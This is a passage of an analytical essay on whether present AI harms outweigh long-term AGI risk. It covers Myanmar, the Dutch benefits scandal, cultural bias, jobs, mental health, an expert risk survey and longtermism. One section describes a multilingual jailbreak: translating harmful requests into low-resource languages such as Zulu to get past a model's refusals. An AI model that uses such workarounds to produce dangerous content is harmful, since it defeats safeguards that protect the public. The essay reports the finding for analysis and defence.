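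A new tool can also change the people who use it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges punish for several reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence. If software gives them a number for how dangerous an offender is but none for rehabilitation, they may start to base their sentences mainly on that number.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the solution to a problem must be software. If defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the bus, paying their fare might do more to get them to court than better predicting who will miss a hearing.

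Selbst and colleagues accept that no designer can plan for every social circumstance. It would therefore be unfair to call every unforeseen harm neglect. The charge is strongest when reasonable inquiry would have revealed the problem or people had already reported it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. The mission also examined Facebook, which was effectively the whole internet for most users in Myanmar.

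Facebook's software decides which posts each person sees and recommends pages and videos, favouring material that people are likely to react to. Amnesty International (2022) argues that this system actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. The company was also badly prepared to notice this hatred. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. According to The Intercept (2018), Facebook dismissed the UN's complaints five times over calls to murder a human rights worker.

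The mission found that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that its response had been slow and ineffective. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had earlier gone further, citing social media's "determining role", as Time reported. But in its report, the mission left open how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it called for an independent examination. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country. Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

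There was also deliberate misuse. UN investigators studied material posted on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017 for the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that they found clear evidence that the army had secretly organised a hate campaign through a network of pages.

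The army and the state bear the main responsibility. The authorities had been pushing the Rohingya out of national life since the 1960s, and soldiers carried out the killings. Facebook's failure was to run a service that most of the country's internet users depended on without enough staff who could read what they wrote. Profit probably contributed, because the company earns money from attention and a poor country brings in little revenue to pay for moderators. But that motive is inferred, and the UN mission's finding was about the company's response. Haste fits the facts better, since the service grew much faster than the staff needed to supervise it. Nobody knows how many people would have been spared if Facebook had acted sooner.

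### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved no profit motive. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks afterwards. In 2013, after news of a benefits fraud involving Bulgarian migrants, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. The tax authority began using a self-learning model that scored claims for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies for suspected fraud and stopped paying allowances to the parents who used them.

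Families under suspicion faced severe consequences because the tax authority treated the allowance as all or nothing. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in December 2021.

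Policy explains more of the scandal than software does, although people often cite it as a warning about AI. If officials had picked claims at random and kept the all-or-nothing rule, they would still have ruined families, but the damage would have been spread more evenly between ethnic groups. If they had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they couldn't justify, a false alarm would usually have meant some paperwork and a modest bill. Haste played a part, because politicians wanted quick results after 2013. The case gives the near-term argument good evidence that present systems can do grave harm, but little evidence that commercial competition is the cause.

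### Whose values chatbots express

A less visible concern is that chatbots give people all over the world the answers a Western adviser would give. Researchers usually test this with questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, trust and other matters. In 2024 Tao and colleagues put ten of these questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers named a country in the prompt, the later models' answers moved closer to those of people in that country for 71–81% of countries, according to a summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

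Those models are now old. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on twelve mostly small or dated models from several parts of the world. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on a standard map of cultural values. All ten, including the Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be.

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much the answers changed when they reworded the instructions or simply asked again. In 42% of the cases they could assess, this noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. A ranking of models from most to least Western would therefore mean little, but the result casts less doubt on the lean that the models share.

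Models released in early 2026 don't adapt much by themselves either. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages. They measured the gap between each model's answers and those of local people on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4 the gap was about 0.34 to begin with, and it changed as follows:

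| What the researchers did | Change in GPT-5.4's gap |
|---|---|
| Asked in the local language | 0.005 wider |
| Said which country the user came from | 0.007 narrower |
| Asked the model to answer as a person from that country | 0.031 narrower |
| Asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer | 0.073 narrower |

The prediction removed about a fifth of the gap, so GPT-5.4 can produce a better picture of local opinion than it normally uses. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, prediction helped no more than role-play did.

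People usually want advice from a chatbot, not survey answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (puts the group first) to 5 (puts the individual first). On average, the replies scored 0.76 higher, or more individualist, than local survey answers would predict. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Among the topics, it was widest for arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the surveys suggested.

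These figures are rough, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The benchmark for advice on arranged marriage, for instance, was how acceptable people in the country find divorce, which is a different question. The two AI judges' ratings were also only moderately correlated (0.58).

### Whether AI makes people write alike

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether people who use a model's writing suggestions start to write like the model. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half wrote unaided, while the rest saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

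The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect. They brought Americans' writing closer to that of unaided Indians by only 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for texts written without AI to 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance, even though an email about leave contains few obvious cultural references. Corrected grammar did not explain the change.

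The content of the essays changed less clearly. The share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without AI to 5 of 36 with it, even though GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. But the descriptions became blander. One unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while an essay written with AI focused on lights, sweets and a time of happiness and warmth.

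Agarwal and colleagues also report that Americans gained more from the tool, but this is true only of the speed gained per accepted suggestion. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A newer experiment suggests that the direction of the shift depends on the software. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write awkward emails to a boss in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an apologetic, deferential AI draft. The researchers counted polite and indirect phrases per 100 words. The Japanese writers' count changed by 3.70 with the direct draft and by only 0.23 with the deferential one. The Americans' count changed by 4.90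 with the deferential draft and by 0.53 with the direct one.

This is partly to be expected, because on average more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, and a draft in a foreign style differs more from what the writer would have written. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts that contrasted strongly, and they counted only people who asked for a draft both times. That included nearly all the Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to write in their own words. The experiment therefore shows the effect on people who accept drafts, and it probably overstates the effect on everyone else.

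It is harder to show that whole societies are starting to write alike, because, as *Technohybridism* (2026) points out, most studies cover single sessions or limited samples. Studies of online forums could fill this gap, but Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that a common method is seriously flawed because some measures of similarity rise simply when texts get longer. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike, relative to liberals, after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of that difference remained, so length explained most of it. Agarwal's experiment largely avoids this problem because its essays were of similar length. The evidence is therefore reasonable for an effect on individual writers but still thin for an effect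 on a whole culture.

### Safeguards that work in some places

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training may not carry over to languages with little text to learn from. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into several languages and gave them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English. An attacker who could try each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani succeeded with 79%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about the models on sale now. But one cause remains: most of the world's languages still get little attention from the field, as shown by research cited in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026).

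Such a gap harms the speakers of those languages, who get a less careful product. It also affects everyone else, because an English speaker with a translation program can use the same weakness to get dangerous instructions. People who worry about catastrophic misuse have as much reason to close the gap as people who worry about fairness.

Safeguards can fail in a major language too. Loi and colleagues report that in AlgorithmWatch's work on chatbots and the German and Swiss elections, the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. German text is plentiful, so a lack of language data is an unlikely explanation. A filter that works for a chancellor may fail for a candidate known only in one region, which would be a small-scale example of the portability trap.

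### Objections

Some of these problems may shrink as models improve. Wedgwood and colleagues got better answers by changing the question. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that searches for good prompts automatically. It brought answers closer to local values on average but failed for some countries. There is demand for such work. In a questionnaire for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), most respondents said that a better match with their culture's values would make them more willing to use AI for value-laden questions.

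But adaptation can turn into stereotyping. Jeripity Venkata found that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated picture of Japan. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models used the word "traditional" disproportionately often when describing non-Western cultures. A chatbot that assumes every Indian user wants traditional advice still neglects the Indian users who don't.

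National averages also hide disagreement within a country. If an Indian woman's in-laws want her to give up her job, a chatbot whose advice matched the average survey answer might tell her to obey. The individualist advice that counts as "bias" in these studies might be what she was hoping for. The surveys themselves are also open to dispute. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' values on two axes from this research tradition, warns that the axes encode a contestable ordering of societies. A gap between a chatbot's answers and a national average is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed.

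A more basic objection is that cultures have always borrowed from one another, and Sakai and colleagues themselves call such change normal. An Indian engineer who wants to sound American to an American employer has lost nothing by the engineer's own standards. Someone who thinks cultural variety is valuable in itself will disagree, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. The complaint is stronger when people have no real choice. Agarwal and colleagues note that users can't give instructions to an email program's autocomplete as they can to a chatbot, so they get its default style unless they keep resisting it.

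### What can be undone

A better moderation system would protect other people, but it can't bring back the Rohingya who died. The Dutch state has promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. That money can't give back the years they spent in debt or their children's childhoods. These harms are permanent for the people who suffered them, even though both societies survived.

A company can change a chatbot's default values by retraining the model or altering its instructions, and the Japanese and American emails shifted toward whatever style the AI draft used. People's habits may be slower to return. When the Japanese employees wrote without AI, their emails were still clearly more deferential than the Americans', so that custom has survived the first years of AI assistants. But those employees were 41 on average and had learned to write to a boss long before ChatGPT. Nobody has yet tracked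 people who learn this from AI drafts.

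## How large the present harms are, and how experts rank them

The second premise of the near-term argument is that today's AI already causes large harms. The Rohingya and Dutch family cases prove that some of these harms are grave, but a few terrible cases aren't enough to estimate the total.

To estimate the total harm, a researcher has to know how many people a system harms, how badly and for how long, and how they would have fared without it. The last of these is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it. Suppose a town records 1,000 frauds one year and 1,100 the next, and criminals used AI in 600 of the 1,100. If nothing else changed, AI added only about 100 frauds, because most of the criminals who used it would have cheated someone anyway.

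An expert in the risk survey by Saeri and colleagues illustrated this problem with eGFR, a formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimated kidney function in certain groups, so those patients missed out on transplants and were more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether all of those deaths count as harm, or only those beyond what the likely alternative would have caused. If the alternative was an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance didn't cover, some of them might have died anyway.

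Another common mistake is to count the people a technology could affect as people it has harmed. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that existential risk distracts from observable harms, and lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as AI's current impact on work. But someone whose job is at risk still has it, and may earn more if AI makes the work more productive.

### Young people's jobs

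The best data are on work, because employers keep payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the rest. Workers over 25 had no comparable gap.

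The 19% is therefore a shortfall relative to other young workers, and it overstates the number of jobs lost. If a group of 1,000 young programmers and 1,000 young electricians had instead split into 950 programmers and 1,050 electricians, the gap would be almost 10%, though nobody would be out of work. In the ADP data, growth in the less exposed occupations offset most, but not all, of the decline. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%, while employment grew in every older age group.

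Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures from exposed jobs also fell and basic pay hardly changed. The decline was steepest in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Payroll records don't show what happened to the people firms didn't hire. Some will have found a job they like just as well, and others may have spent a year unemployed, but both count equally toward a percentage gap in employment.

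### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful to call their results descriptive. They don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, and they tested several rival explanations. In firms with records going back to 2018, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison allowed for | How far young workers' employment growth lagged in the most exposed jobs |
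|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, which could be chance |

Education makes the biggest difference, possibly because AI is best at what universities teach. In that case, education is part of how AI does harm, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. But graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is better. The data can't show which explanation is right.

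Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the AI explanation in an earlier version of the research was flawed. One rival explanation is that American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Allowing for interest rates barely changes the result, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure that predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

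The pandemic is another possible cause. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, when exposed jobs were already back to their usual position, and the aftereffects of the pandemic don't easily explain why they kept falling for more than three years.

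The most serious doubt is whether the ADP firms are typical. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, a big national survey found a gap of only 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The national harm may therefore be much smaller than the headline result suggests. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

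France looks broadly similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. They also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. That is closer to a count of people affected, but some of them will have stayed in an old job or taken a temporary one.

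*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes AI's net effect on jobs as still uncertain, because too little time has passed and too few firms have adopted AI for research to determine it. The study does attribute some early redundancies to AI, mainly in finance and IT.

Canadian results give less support to the AI explanation. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. Growth was weaker for young people, as in the US, but also for people without a degree, who tend to work in jobs less exposed to AI (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*).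 MoneySense summarised the finding of another Statistics Canada study in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, trace the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 mainly to teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed. Few teenagers would have been working as programmers or accountants, so AI probably didn't cause most of that unemployment. Still, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty getting hired in jobs highly exposed to AI, while people lost or left those jobs at about the same rate as other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the same pattern, although the Bank measured it from 2019, well before ChatGPT.

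AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job in occupations exposed to AI, at least in the US. The evidence doesn't support claims of mass unemployment, but the effect could grow later because firms are still working out how to use the technology.

### Chatbots and mental health

The mental health cases are more severe than a delayed career, but their number and causes are harder to establish. *New York Times* reporters found nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users. These are only known cases, so they can't be used to calculate the rate among all users.

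OpenAI's own figures are much larger. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis or mania in their conversations.

These are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT. Some of them would have been in distress without it, and may have turned to it because nobody else was awake. It could have comforted them, made things worse or had no effect. Even so, the figures matter for policy because a small change in how ChatGPT responds could help or hurt many vulnerable people.

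Court records have the opposite weakness. A lawsuit can bring out whole conversations and internal company documents, so a judge or jury may be able to decide whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death. But the number of lawsuits depends on which families find out what happened and can get a lawyer, so it is a poor measure of how common such deaths are.

A randomised trial would be the best way to separate cause from correlation, because people would be assigned to use the chatbot at random. Trials suit common effects, such as changes in loneliness over a few weeks, but are nearly useless for rare crises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot raised the yearly risk of a psychiatric emergency from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. A trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Yet among 500 million users, the same increase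 would mean 100,000 extra emergencies a year.

Companies could measure these harms better than outside researchers can. OpenAI could use its A/B tests to check whether signs of distress become more common with one version of ChatGPT than with another. This could show which design is safer, though not whether people would be better off without any chatbot.

There is good reason to suspect that chatbots affect people differently from other software. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that fluent conversation encourages people to see a mind behind the words, even when they know they are talking to a program. They group 21 concerns about this tendency into five categories, including emotional risks and risks to people's control over their own lives. Their conceptual review makes it more plausible that a flattering chatbot could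 harm someone, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Fraud, sexual deepfakes and false information

Fraud causes measurable losses, but much of it would happen without AI. While testing their survey, Saeri and colleagues found existing estimates that put the yearly damage from some of its risks above 10 billion dollars. They cite research on cybercrime, which was already a large business before voice cloning existed. One of their experts worries that fake voices and personalised messages have made scams cheap to run on a large scale. This is credible, but a victim who sends money after a phone call may never learn whether the caller's voice was real, so police fraud totals don't show how much AI added unless someone checks.

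AI's contribution is easier to identify with sexual deepfakes. Each picture is itself a harm, and investigators can find and count the pictures, as campaigners did for the 23,000 images of children they attributed to Grok. People could make fake pictures with editing software before, but this took skill and time, and many of those who typed a request to Grok would probably never have bothered. The number of images still differs from the number of victims, since one child may appear in many pictures. It also doesn't show how many strangers saw each one, which could be thousands.

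The harm from false information is harder to measure than either. A false claim does damage when someone believes it and acts on it, so view counts are a poor guide. A fake video of a politician might reach ten million people and change no votes, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill the only person who reads it. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know what people believed beforehand, what they did afterwards and what they would have read instead.

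It is reasonable to believe that AI does serious harm in each of these areas. But the available figures measure different things, such as stolen dollars, images and views, so we can't simply add them up and compare the total with the risk from AGI.

### What AI gives in return

The benefits are also real and hard to measure. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted from late February to early April. Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of those, or about a fifth of all firms that size, said it had already made them more productive. The productivity figures rely on managers' impressions, and 38% of firms said the main obstacle to using AI more was that they had no use for it.

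The gains may not reach the people who are harmed. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expected higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. If the firms are right, owners would benefit more than customers, and a young person who can't find a job would gain little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divide by age. In occupations where AI mostly helps people with their work, employment rose slightly for those over 40.

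When people decide where to direct more effort, the harm they can prevent matters more than whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms overall. Many of the benefits don't depend on the harms. Grok, for example, could have summarised documents just as well without generating images that undressed children. Some people would still conclude that present AI is a success because its benefits exceed its harms. That might be a fair answer to someone who wants to ban it, but it is a weaker answer to someone who wants to make it safer.

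### What 272 experts expected

Nobody can add up the harms directly, so another approach is to ask people who study them. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. Almost half worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI.

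The survey covered 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An unsure expert could, for example, put 50 points on "substantial", 40 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least 100 billion dollars, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Experts answered once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once on the assumption that they would take sensible, cost-effective measures. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

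| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, accidents or the system's own goals. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. "False information" refers only to AI that misleads people by mistake, since deliberate propaganda was a separate risk.

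Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. With safeguards, five stayed above 10%. Three of those are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

This doesn't mean the experts considered some catastrophe almost certain. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap. A single AI-assisted attack on power grids could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a result of reckless competition. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability.

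### Why neither side wins the ranking

The risk categories don't match the split between futurists and presentists. Dangerous capabilities and weapons have the highest chances of catastrophe, which futurists can cite in their favour. Presentists can cite false information and the concentration of power, which they have warned about for years and which are almost as severe on average. But a terrorist could use the dangerous capabilities of a system far short of AGI, and a company that controlled an AGI would be an extreme case of concentrated power. The risk closest to the futurists' main fear, AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe without safeguards and wasn't among the five most severe.

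The choice between average severity and the chance of catastrophe also matters. Take two invented risks:

| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 |

Risks A and B tie on the average because each step on the scale counts the same, even though the steps represent very different numbers of deaths. "Substantial" means up to 99 deaths, "severe" up to a million and "catastrophic" more than a million. If a severe outcome kills 10,000 people and a catastrophic one kills a million, A causes about 203,000 deaths on average and B about 104,000. Counting expected deaths would therefore put A far ahead. But someone who gives more weight to the less extreme outcomes, perhaps because the evidence for them is better, might prefer to work on B.

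Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. Part of the reason may be that only experts in the relevant field rated its severity, while every expert could choose any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some harms. It covered ten kinds, including deaths, financial losses and damage to privacy, but had no category for loneliness or lost skills. A present harm that affects millions of people slightly could easily score low on such a scale.

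The threshold for catastrophe is also loose. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so an expert could predict a "catastrophe" from unemployment without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues admit that different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

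The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists may exaggerate the dangers of their own field. Specialists have tended to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records have. The panel was small for some risks, with only 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, so the panel is a poor basis for judging harm in places like Myanmar.

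The most interesting result for the moderate conclusion, which concerns where the next unit of effort should go, is that experts expected cost-effective measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost ten percentage points. This seems to favour work on extreme risks, although a risk that starts at 21.5% has more room to fall than one that starts at 12.8%, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

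The survey gives even less support to the strong conclusion, that present harms are more serious in total. It only covers the period up to 2030 and has no separate category for extinction. An attack that kills two million people and a disaster that kills everyone both count as "catastrophic", although the second would kill about 4,000 times as many people and make recovery impossible.

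## Whether future generations outweigh people harmed now

If a disaster killed everyone alive, about eight billion people would die. Longtermists think most of the loss would lie in the future generations who would never be born. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everybody would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity. If so, even a small risk of extinction from AGI might outweigh all the harm AI does today. Premise 4 of the near-term argument, that the stakes in the far future do not override the claims of people alive now, would then be false.

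### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue from four premises:

- The expected number of future people is enormous.
- A person's welfare matters equally, whenever that person lives.
- Some things people can do now would predictably improve the far future.
- The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cautiously estimates the expected number of future people at 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive today. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, until Earth becomes uninhabitable. A billion years is ten million centuries, which at ten billion lives a century makes 10¹⁷ lives, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.

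Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle space or create conscious computer programs. They cite rough figures for how many lives different futures would contain:

| Future | Number of lives |
|---|---|
| Humans stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species | 10¹⁴ |
| The same, with conscious computer programs | 10¹⁸ |
| Humans settle the Solar System | 10²⁷ |
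| Humans settle the Milky Way | 10³⁶ |
| Conscious programs settle the Milky Way | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest future that someone takes seriously. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives, while a 50% chance that humanity soon dies out only halves the total. Some readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on such scenarios, so Greaves and MacAskill also test their argument with 10¹⁴ expected lives.

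The premise of equal weight rules out caring less about someone's welfare just because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years' time and saving two people in a hundred years' time. If nothing else differs, it seems clearly better to save two.

To explain how anyone could affect the far future, they compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Human extinction would be one such hole, and permanent rule by a powerful AI could be another. An action that changes the odds of the world falling into one of them could make a lasting difference.

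The last step is to multiply the number of future people by the reduction in the risk of extinction. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and a project cuts that risk by a millionth of one percentage point, the expected gain is a million lives. With 10²⁴ future people, the gain is ten quadrillion lives, which is more than a million times the number of people now alive and therefore larger than any count of the people AI harms today.

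So far the claim is only about which options do the most good. Whether anyone has a duty to choose them is a further question, which Greaves and colleagues address with the example of a shallow pond. Nobody has to ruin their clothes to fetch a child's football, even if the child's joy would outweigh the annoyance, but anyone must wade in to save a drowning child. They conclude that people must do what is best when it is much better than the alternatives and requires little more sacrifice from them. They think reducing existential risk is like saving the drowning child.

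### If the danger never ends

The future will be long only if humanity survives century after century. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much this matters, using a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive for 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. If people halve the risk for this century only, they have a 90% chance of surviving it, and if they do, they get this century plus another four on average. The expected total is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. If the risk is 2% a century, humanity can expect 49 more centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, which is also a gain of half a century.

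In this model, even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only as much as one century of human life. At ten billion lives a century, that is still a vast benefit, but 10,000 times smaller than 10¹⁴ lives. Higher risk also doesn't make prevention more valuable in the model, contrary to popular assumption, because a more dangerous future is shorter, so there is less of it to save.

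The estimate of 10¹⁴ lives is hard to reconcile with a high and constant risk. For humanity to have even a 0.1% chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk would have to average less than one in a million per century. Anyone who accepts this estimate and thinks the risk is now 20% must therefore believe that it may soon fall almost to nothing. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, he calculates, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, but only three if the period lasts 20 centuries.

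Thorstad illustrates this with an example. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should spend a great deal on safety. Someone who faces the same daily risk all year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Some longtermists hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united, but a government that went from serving 5% of the world's people to serving all of them would be responsible for only 20 times as many, which is far too small a change to explain the necessary drop in risk. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger. This is a large omission for people worried about AGI, since many of them expect a well-designed system to protect humanity from other threats.

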